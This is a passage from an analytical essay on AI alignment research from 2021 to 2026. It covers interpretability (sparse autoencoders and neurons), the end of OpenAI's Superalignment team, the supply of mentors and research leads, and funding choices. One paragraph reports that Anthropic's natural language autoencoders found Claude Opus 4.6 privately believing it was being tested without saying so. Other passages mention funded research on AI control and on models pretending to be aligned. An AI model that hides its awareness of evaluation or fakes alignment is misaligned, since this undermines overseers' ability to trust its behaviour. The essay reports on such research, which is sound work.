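Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. When the team gave a linear probe the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, its score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, so it would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order. On familiar prompts the score fell by only 0.0018, so a test using only those prompts would have missed the larger drop.

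The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks distinguished the two original collections very well, because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. They acknowledge that this made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, since the probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

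Smith and colleagues didn't think these results alone justified a change of direction, but disappointing results from several other groups persuaded them. Those groups had tried using SAEs for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. The team gave SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but kept them as one tool among several.

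Later evidence supports this caution. In 2026 *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well while describing it in terms of the wrong features.

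By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had changed its overall approach as well as its opinion of one method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on tasks it could test. If a linear probe solved a problem, the team would not need a more elaborate method.

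Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes bad behavior harder to catch by reading their output.

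### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating that researchers might not have needed SAEs to untangle neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's activity as sparsely with its neurons as with SAE features.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, arguing that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, including evidence that Cammarata and Olah had found. *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata never saw another such circuit, and now thinks that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. In the image network that Cammarata and Olah had studied, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After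 ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were.

Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90 percent of the "neuron poles" in one language model have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative half of a neuron's range. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated things began with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

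Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. A test by Goodfire, where Cammarata works, avoids some of these judgments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

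Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds to two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name John for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

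The case for neurons isn't settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 percent rise in error to 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person trying to explain one prediction has to deal with all of those neurons, however small their share of the network. If this trend continues, networks as a whole could become harder to understand as they grow, even if each neuron is readable.

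The neuron results also don't explain DeepMind's findings, because DeepMind's SAEs read the residual stream rather than the neurons. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-like compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, researchers may still need a way to untangle the residual stream, even though SAEs have not done it well.

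Research on neurons still needs simple comparisons with other methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is useful because neurons need no extra training.

### Whether the crowd was necessary

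Noticing that SAEs had serious problems did not require many researchers. In July 2024 or soon after, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a model's activations at just one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually left the model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An increase in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because error gets harder to reduce as it falls.

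DeepMind's Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true but that SAEs might still be useful despite poor reconstruction. To settle that, someone had to try them on practical tasks, which required good SAEs for fairly large models. DeepMind could run its test partly because it had already built Gemma Scope, so the agenda's growth helped produce the evidence against its most popular method.

Even so, few people ran the decisive tests. Smith's team had eight authors and Arora's had four. The agenda needed several such teams, because Smith and colleagues considered agreement between groups much stronger evidence than any one result. But a handful of teams working separately could have provided that agreement without a hundred people in the agenda.

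Many of the others seem to have improved SAEs by measures that didn't show whether the SAEs were useful. One common measure was the average interpretability of an SAE's features. Smith and colleagues describe an SAE that would score misleadingly well on this measure. Most of its features would each detect one particular pair of words, which is easy to interpret, while a few incomprehensible features would do nearly all of the reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong, simple alternative. Crowding made this worse only if newcomers copied the measures that others used. With the right comparisons, the same number of people might have found the limits of SAEs a year earlier.

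The field's treatment of neurons looks more like the premature abandonment in Zollman's model. Researchers stopped studying neurons directly because of one circuit in an image network and some discouraging scores from language models, and then produced much less of the evidence that might have changed their minds. However, a minority kept going, and Tigges and colleagues cite work on neurons from nearly every year between 2021 and 2026. The early pessimism was also partly reasonable, since the tools of 2023 failed to explain most neurons.

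Zollman's problem could now recur with researchers leaving an agenda instead of joining one. DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand networks completely, just as Cammarata argues that the outlook for doing so is far better than people thought. Both teams have good reasons, and Goodfire is still pursuing complete understanding. But if most researchers followed the two large companies, the field would again be slow to discover its mistake if they had left too early.

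### An agenda that branched

The earlier worked example assumes that an agenda stays the same as it grows, but interpretability changed. In the example, an agenda of 80 people has reached more than 99.9 percent of its maximum chance of success. Interpretability had about 80 people in 2023, so on the example's assumptions, researchers who joined later would have added almost nothing to its chance of success.

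Pragmatic interpretability is one result. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists it as a separate agenda in 2025, with an estimated 30 to 60 people. Another is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Like an SAE, it turns a network's activity into something people can read and then reconstructs the activity from that, but it uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. One copy of a language model describes the activity in words, a second copy tries to recover the activity from the description, and training rewards both for accurate recovery.

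Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. One of the project's leaders, Subhash Kantamneni, had earlier led one of the studies that had disappointing results with SAEs. Experience with a failing method thus seems to have helped produce a different one, although the model's descriptions could be plausible but wrong.

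Whether these branches count as separate agendas depends on whether they would fail together. A new way of training SAEs is not much of a hedge against SAEs failing. Pragmatic interpretability is a hedge, since it can use linear probes even if SAEs never work. Research on neurons is a partial hedge, because it doesn't require a second network. None of these branches hedges against the possibility that networks contain little that people can read.

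Branching has one advantage over founding agendas from outside, which is that most people who led the new branches had learned to do research in the original agenda. The field therefore didn't have to find a newcomer able to lead each branch. This means that putting more people on an agenda can raise the number of agendas a few years later. A funder who counted agendas only at the time of each grant would overestimate how much variety the field loses when people join existing work.

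Work on SAEs has also continued. Goodfire withdrew its SAE interface by February 2026, according to a note on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a "valuable tool" and presents a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Superalignment and the risk of one institution

OpenAI concentrated on one agenda in a different way. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and by Jan Leike, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run and improve it.

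In its best-known work, published that December, the team tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the team used a small model as a stand-in for the person. They trained GPT-4 on labels, mistakes included, from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, with a method that encouraged confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its full ability. The team also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, and some of its members worked on the SAE for GPT-4.

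Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down its requests. By the end of 2025, the team still had no named successor.

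The Superalignment team had several ideas but lost its company's support, which doesn't show that its ideas were wrong. With SAEs, by contrast, one idea disappointed at several institutions that kept employing the same researchers. This difference matters for how a field should spread its risks. Suppose each idea has a 20 percent chance of being right, each institution has a 50 percent chance of supporting its teams long enough to find out, and all these chances are independent.

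| Arrangement | Chance of success | Most that adding more could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One idea at one institution | 10% | n/a |
| One idea at three institutions | 17.5% | 20%, by adding institutions |
| Three ideas at one institution | 24% | 50%, by adding ideas |
| Three ideas, each at its own institution | 27% | 100%, by adding both |

The numbers are invented, but different numbers would not change the kinds of limits in the last column. Adding institutions can't fix a wrong idea, and a field with many ideas still depends on one company if that company houses them all. Both of the bottom rows have three agendas, so counting agendas would not reveal this dependence on one company.

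The table also assumes that an idea is lost when its institution stops supporting it. If researchers managed to continue elsewhere half of the time, the chance of success for three ideas at one institution would rise from 24 to 37 percent. Similar work did continue elsewhere after Superalignment ended. Leike went to Anthropic, where he leads a team on scalable alignment, and the 2025 Shallow Review lists new papers by other groups on learning from weak supervisors. The Superalignment researchers could take their ideas with them because they had published much of their work, while MIRI's researchers had published little of their largest program. But a plan that depended on running an automated researcher at scale still needed a company willing to supply the computing power, which the researchers could not take with them.

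## The supply of mentors and research leads, 2021 to 2026

If most new research leads come from existing agendas, as they did in interpretability, starting more agendas requires experienced researchers with time to train others.

### Kidd's memo, three years on

In his 2023 memo, Kidd called the shortage of research leads the main obstacle to pursuing more agendas at once. Contributors were easier to find, partly because courses such as ARENA teach machine learning skills and rely on machine learning tutors, who are plentiful. Other groups could copy these courses without taking time from alignment researchers. The pool of contributors is also larger because they don't have to share a lead's values as closely.

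Kidd gave four examples. Redwood Research had shrunk, partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers. Few alignment organizations had started, despite enormous interest. MIRI had a long hiring freeze, then hired five people as soon as one promising lead joined. Anthropic was hiring a lot, but its safety teams were still small.

Two of these examples are now out of date. Nearly half of the active organizations in McAleese's table started in 2023 or later. In The Cognitive Revolution's January 2026 interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling. He believed that one person on the Anthropic team had 18 direct reports. A team can apparently grow very fast with few managers, at least for a while. The MIRI example also looks weaker. A new lead could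 attract a team, but MIRI later cut back its alignment research.

Kidd still thinks leads are scarce. Hiring managers tell him they have money and vacancies but few good enough applicants, because a team with so few managers wants recruits who will soon manage others. MATS heard much the same when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations prefer people who need almost no supervision.

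Part of a research lead's job may be easier to fill than the rest. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls research management a "substantial bottleneck" but adds that a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. At MATS, research managers hold regular check-ins with fellows, help with stalled projects and comment on research plans. A lead who hands off this work can supervise more people but still has to choose the research questions.

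Much of the evidence for a shortage comes from Kidd and MATS, which trains researchers and so has a stake in the answer. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of publications on the subject and reached a similar conclusion, but warned that most of the review relied heavily on these two sources.

According to MATS's records, 87 people applied to be mentors in its winter 2024–25 program. Together they wanted to supervise about 223 fellows, far more than the 80 places available. But MATS's advisors didn't rate all of the applicants highly, and supervising someone for three months is a much smaller commitment than employing them.

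### The training pipeline

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 with a pilot program of about five people, including Kidd. Two years later, it had 63 fellows and 20 mentors. In summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the number of mentors grew fivefold while the number of fellows roughly doubled. That year MATS began running three programs a year instead of two.

MATS has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 of them, or 5.7 percent, received offers. MATS has also become more selective about mentors. It accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27 percent for winter 2026.

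Other programs have emerged alongside it. SPAR, which also matches newcomers with mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Since early 2025, Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into a four-month fellowship. More than 65 percent of them have published work from it, and more than 35 percent of those in past cohorts later joined the company. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* gives the corresponding figures for the first cohort alone as over 80 and over 40 percent. Later fellows have had less time to publish, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the program got worse as it grew.

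Most alumni seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current and former members of nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80 percent were working in AI safety. Clay calls this a rough indication, because AI tools extracted some of the data and Clay judged by eye what counted as safety work. The sample also includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field may be less likely to mention it.

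These figures are hard to reconcile with the headcounts. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80 percent of them stayed in the field, it would gain at least 1,600 people in a year, while McAleese's growth rates imply a gain of about 150. Some people do more than one fellowship (11 percent of Clay's sample did another afterward), and many alumni may work at places McAleese didn't count. But a gap this large suggests that either the headcounts miss a lot of people or far fewer than 80 percent of alumni from most fellowships stay in the field.

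The number of agendas depends on how many alumni become leads, but the surveys counted jobs. The nearest figures come from MATS, which says that 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups and that its 527 alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives, or about six per 100 alumni. Some of these don't do research, and the figures leave out alumni who lead agendas inside existing organizations, so the true share of alumni who become leads could be higher or lower.

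### How fast leads can multiply

Suppose that each lead trains three people a year and that 5 percent of them become leads. Every 100 leads then produce 15 more each year, so the number of leads grows by 15 percent a year, compared with 21 to 26 percent for headcount. If every agenda needs its own lead, the number of agendas can't keep growing faster than the number of leads. This limits β to at most 0.73 if headcount grows by 21 percent a year, and 0.60 if it grows by 26 percent.

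In a field of 600 people with 60 leads and 60 agendas, ten years of 21 percent growth would raise the headcount to about 4,000. Keeping ten people per agenda would require about 400 leads, but there would be only 243. The average agenda would therefore have 17 people, regardless of which team size worked best.

The calculation so far assumes that trainees become leads at once and that leads never leave. Suppose instead that trainees need three more years of experience, and that a share d of leads leaves every year. If each lead trains m people a year and a share p of them become leads, the number of leads is multiplied each year by x, where

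x = 1 − d + mp/x³

The formula divides by x³ because this year's new leads trained three years ago, when there were fewer leads to train them. The table uses d = 5 percent and headcount growth of 21 percent.

| Trained per lead each year | Share who become leads | Growth in leads with no delay or departures | Growth with both | Highest lasting β with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0 |
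| 3 | 5% | 15% | 7% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 15% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 15% | 45% | 21% | 0.98 |

With one trainee per lead, the field only replaces the leads it loses. In the second row, the 4,000 people would have about 120 leads after ten years, or one for every 34 people. The number of agendas can grow as fast as headcount only in the last row, where about one trainee in seven becomes a lead.

In the formula, doubling the number of people each lead trains has the same effect as doubling the share who become leads. In practice, a lead with six trainees may prepare each of them less well. In a 2024 MATS survey of early alumni, the least helpful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience.

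Three trainees per mentor a year is about right for MATS. Its summer 2026 program had 1.2 fellows per mentor, so each mentor would have between three and four a year if all of them took part in all three programs. The figure may be much too low for the field as a whole. With ten people per agenda, a field of about 750 would have 75 leads. If 2,000 people complete fellowships in a year and 1 percent of them become leads, the field gains 20 leads, an increase of 27 percent before departures. If 5 percent become leads, the number of leads would more than double.

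Those 75 leads can't be doing all the mentoring, since MATS alone has 100 mentors. Many mentors must be people who can supervise a project but don't direct an agenda, and their trainees may be less likely to become leads. So the supply of leads could limit β severely or hardly at all, depending on what fraction of trainees become leads, which the published surveys don't measure.

Better selection probably wouldn't raise that rate much. MATS (2026) analyzed several years of its own applications and found that the information in them explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Even the fellowship may be too short to identify future leads. Some organizations MATS interviewed said a three-month project often doesn't distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only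 under close supervision.

AI could make leads scarcer relative to the work available. The organizations in the same interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research judgment who can direct AI systems. An agenda that once needed a lead and nine contributors might then need a lead and two contributors. The same number of people could run three times as many agendas, but only with three times as many leads. Newcomers would also have fewer junior jobs in which to learn to lead.

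### The dispute over founders

In November 2025, Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that people who start organizations get less status, pay and attention in AI safety than researchers do. According to Kidd, applications to mentor at MATS were rising by 50 percent a year, but the number of researchers in the field by only 25 percent. He wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years, which would take growth of 33 to 78 percent a year, and he saw founders and training programs as the main constraint. He acknowledged a conflict of interest because he builds such organizations himself.

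Kidd expected some readers to object that the field doesn't have enough good ideas to employ so many people. He replied that AI control, scalable oversight, interpretability, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from models) and several other agendas could absorb many more. If he is right, this mainly supports scaling up existing agendas. New organizations would help, but they could all work on those agendas, so β could be low. His other reply supports a higher β. He argued that if ideas are the constraint, the field should fund many attempts to find them, including programs like Refine, and accept that most will fail.

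One critic, an experienced grantmaker, agreed that more people should found organizations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The critic argued that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large organization such as Anthropic or DeepMind, which can hire many people. The critic thought that the best founders had usually written a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem. A founder's judgment matters more in alignment than in an ordinary market, because an alignment organization has no customers to show it whether its work is any good. The critic expected that young people given general encouragement to found something would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which might make things worse.

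Neel Nanda, who has mentored many MATS fellows, also recommended getting experience before founding an organization. Founders constantly have to make difficult judgments without a mentor, and they often get no clear sign when they are wrong. Nanda thought that this applied even to organizations within an existing agenda, and that most attempts to start an interpretability organization looked doomed. He struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one very experienced co-founder.

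Kidd answered that people learn to found organizations by doing it, as they learn research. He pointed out that Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him, but had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. Kidd also thought that a healthy system would have many small start-ups, most of which would fail. He agreed that strong researchers should lead research start-ups, so the disagreement was less about new research agendas than about organizations that do training or advocacy.

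It is unclear from the record how often new organizations fail. Few of the older organizations in McAleese's table have closed, but short-lived ones are the easiest to leave off such a list, and an organization can survive for years without achieving much. Zurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders.

The value of encouraging junior founders depends on what their staff would otherwise do. Suppose each attempt takes five people two years, and succeeds 10 percent of the time with a junior founder and 40 percent with an experienced one. Each success then takes an average of 100 person-years with a junior founder and 25 with an experienced one. If the staff could otherwise have worked productively in an established agenda, the junior attempts are a poor use of them. If they would otherwise have been among the thousands of applicants fellowships turn away, the field loses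 much less, though it still pays their salaries.

The critic also feared that rapid growth was lowering quality, saying that the typical MATS participant had become worse with each recent cohort and that half could no longer explain why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd called the second claim incorrect and said that fellows' technical ability had consistently risen, citing mentors' ratings among other evidence. The ratings that MATS later published support neither account very well, because the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no clear trend. But the mentors changed over that period, and a mentor who mainly wants experiments done may give a high rating to someone with little understanding of the wider problem.

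### Whether mentors reproduce their own agendas

New leads add to the number of agendas only if they start one instead of continuing their mentor's. In the earlier example, if the number of leads grew by 15 percent a year, 183 people would become leads over ten years. If two thirds of them continued their mentors' agendas, the other 61 would start new ones, raising the number of agendas from 60 to 121. β over the decade would then be 0.37, about half of what it would be if every new lead started an agenda.

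In most programs, mentors strongly influence what newcomers work on. SPAR's mentors define their projects before anyone applies. At Anthropic, mentors "pitch" their ideas and fellows choose among them. This arrangement suits someone with four months and little experience, but it spreads agendas that already have mentors. SPAR's spring list included at least five projects from MIRI staff on international agreements about AI, which reflects MIRI's current work rather than the mathematics it was once known for.

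The choice of mentors also affects which agendas get trainees. MATS describes its process as a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. An agenda that the advisors don't rate highly may therefore get no trainees. MATS accepted mentors who scored at least 7 out of 10, then added some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. One reader of Kidd's post on founders complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on the real technical problems in favor of mentors working on easier ones. Kidd described a shift from theoretical to empirical work.

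Mentoring doesn't have to produce followers. In 2023, Kidd advised newcomers to "download, but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how a mentor thinks without accepting the mentor's conclusions. As evidence that this works, he cited MATS fellows who had published useful criticism of their mentors' agendas, including natural abstractions. Such criticism can improve an agenda or help others decide to leave it, but it doesn't amount to a new agenda.

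In the 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that new agendas mostly come from experienced researchers. Many had been experts in another subject. Others had no doctorate but had spent years at MIRI, such as Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control, and Evan Hubinger, who studied how trained systems might acquire goals of their own. Kidd also named Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, who came through MATS but took up Daniel Murfet's agenda. Kidd chose these examples after they had succeeded, so they don't show how many people with similar backgrounds tried and failed, but they suggest that Refine's three months were too short.

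Kidd thought that people who are good at advancing an existing agenda should keep doing so, because the field's central ideas were still its most promising. That leaves new agendas to a fairly small group who need time more than instruction. About three quarters of MATS fellows already continue for another six months or more after the main program, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that they become more independent as they go.

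In August 2026, MATS announced a Residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months each. One of its three tracks is for people founding new agendas or organizations, and excludes anyone who wants to extend an existing agenda. A field with 60 agendas and a β of 0.5 needs about six more agendas a year when headcount grows by 21 percent. If ten residents a year each started an agenda, they would more than meet that need, but they would not also replace the 12 agendas that would end each year if a fifth stopped, as happened between the first two Shallow Reviews. MATS planned to make final offers to the first residents in late December 2026.

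## Funders' choices between new and established agendas, 2022 to 2026

Someone who starts an agenda during a residency still needs funding after the residency ends. Outside the AI companies, most funding for alignment research comes from a few philanthropic funders and the UK government. They can fund new agendas or give more money to the ones they already know.

### The collapse of the FTX fund

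The FTX Future Fund, backed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began making grants in February 2022 for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By the end of June it had committed about $130 million, some of it through outside people with their own grantmaking budgets. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund could not honor many of the grants it had promised. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, chose to return $1.25 million it had already received because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

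Most alignment organizations seem to have survived FTX's collapse. Of the 39 in McAleese's table that existed at the end of 2022, 36 were still active in 2025. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, so it could replace some of that funding. But McAleese's table probably misses many short-lived projects, and small, early projects had the least money in reserve.

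The field would find it harder to replace its largest funder today. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, about 70 percent of the total for the funders it lists. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as other funders grow. But counting funders overstates their independence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long distributed the money of one investor, Jaan Tallinn, and in 2026 nearly half of the money in its main round came from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main backers.

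A small agenda can also lose a grant for reasons unrelated to its research. John Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda has between one and ten people, and in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to him over public statements it found objectionable.

### Two open calls

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas to attract proposals. It offered about $40 million over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, enough for 8 of the largest grants or 800 of the smallest.

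Open Philanthropy marked eight areas in the call as favorites, including tests of AI control and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It set a high bar for three others, including entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence, even though it thought it quite possible that none of the existing approaches would be sufficient. New organizations also faced a higher bar than other applicants. The long list of areas therefore didn't mean that Open Philanthropy was mainly looking for new agendas, but it encouraged variety within existing ones, for example by asking for alternatives to sparse autoencoders.

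UK AISI's Alignment Project sought applicants more widely, and its first round attracted them from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million and grew to £27 million as more backers joined. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*), and the average for the 60 projects was about £450,000. Four Canadian projects in the program received $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Justine Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

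Many of the grantees came from outside alignment. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behavior easier to predict (UK AISI). Refine was meant to attract people with unfamiliar ideas but mostly drew effective altruists and rationalists. The Alignment Project didn't have to train its recruits because it could recruit professors who already knew how to lead research, but the professors may return to their old subjects when the grants end.

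UK AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but by August it considered a similar program unlikely that year. Several members of the team that ran the first round were founding a new organization, Resolution. Projects from the first round may therefore have to find another funder just as they begin to produce results.

### Small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for Refine, specialized in small and speculative projects. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, totaling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one person for several months.

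The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's departing head explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants they were most excited about, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, also created legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund. The head doesn't mention a shortage of good projects.

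Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that accepting applications from anyone turns up projects that no funder would have thought to request. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. EA Funds expects most of these grants to achieve little, but expects a few large successes to justify the rest.

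The table gives Manifund's estimates for five funders. They cover all of AI safety, including policy and training programs.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | $35 million | 88 | $400,000 | $64 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
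| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $42,000 | $8 million |
| LTFF and its successor | $1.2 million | 20 | $60,000 | $4 million |

Other small-grant programs grew as the LTFF shrank. Manifund's grantmaking.ai divided $1 million among 33 of its 581 applicants. The training organization BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity by November 2026, nearly all that year. These averaged about $7,200, which can pay for an event or some computing power but not for an agenda, so the number of grants is a poor guide to how many new agendas funders are supporting.

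### Large grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving has moved strongly toward scaling up. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and training at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Redwood Research, which developed AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

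The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. If there were enough people to lead them, the full $160 million could seed 640 agendas at $250,000 each.

Much of the research at Resolution, a new organization, continues existing work. Its founders come from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the developmental interpretability group. It plans to have 40 to 80 people within two years and is interested in five areas, including scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory. If it divided its people evenly among all five, each area would have 8 to 16, close to the best team size in the earlier worked example. One large grant can therefore pay for several agendas of moderate size.

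Resolution gives several reasons for housing several agendas in one organization. AI companies may share their most capable unreleased models only with organizations that have strong security, and the agendas can split the cost of that security. A large organization may also find it easier to raise money. Agendas can also fill gaps in one another's results. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behavior to train, which scalable oversight might supply. If separate organizations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have few chances to make such connections.

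Established agendas also have leads a funder already knows and past results it can examine. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for would-be founders advises some of them to start a team inside an existing organization instead, where they can use its expertise and reputation.

Resolution acknowledges some of the drawbacks. Its research directors will control hiring and research in their own areas, to preserve the independence of small teams. But it may hire experienced people who would otherwise found organizations, and it doesn't plan to train researchers who still need much mentoring. Coefficient Giving is also its only funder at first, so all its agendas could lose funding at the same time.

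### AE Studio's case for neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, made the opposite case in December 2023. The company had used its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces and was now expanding into alignment. It argued that alignment researchers had properly explored only a small part of the possible directions. It thought the popular agendas might be better than similar alternatives but still not good enough, so it planned to try many neglected ideas.

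It supported this with a simple calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1 percent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 1,000 approaches, the chance that the list includes a crucial one is more than 99 percent, assuming that all the approaches are equally promising. If each is 3 percent less promising than the one before, the chance with 100 approaches is only 27 percent, and adding more could never raise it above about 28 percent. The chance that someone will also recognize a crucial approach and develop it far enough to matter is lower.

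AE Studio's initial list had ten ideas, but only six were lines of research. Three of those six relied on brain-computer interfaces, so they could fail together. The other four ideas on the list were recruiting people from neglected disciplines, encouraging safety businesses, lending engineers to alignment researchers, and lobbying governments for research money.

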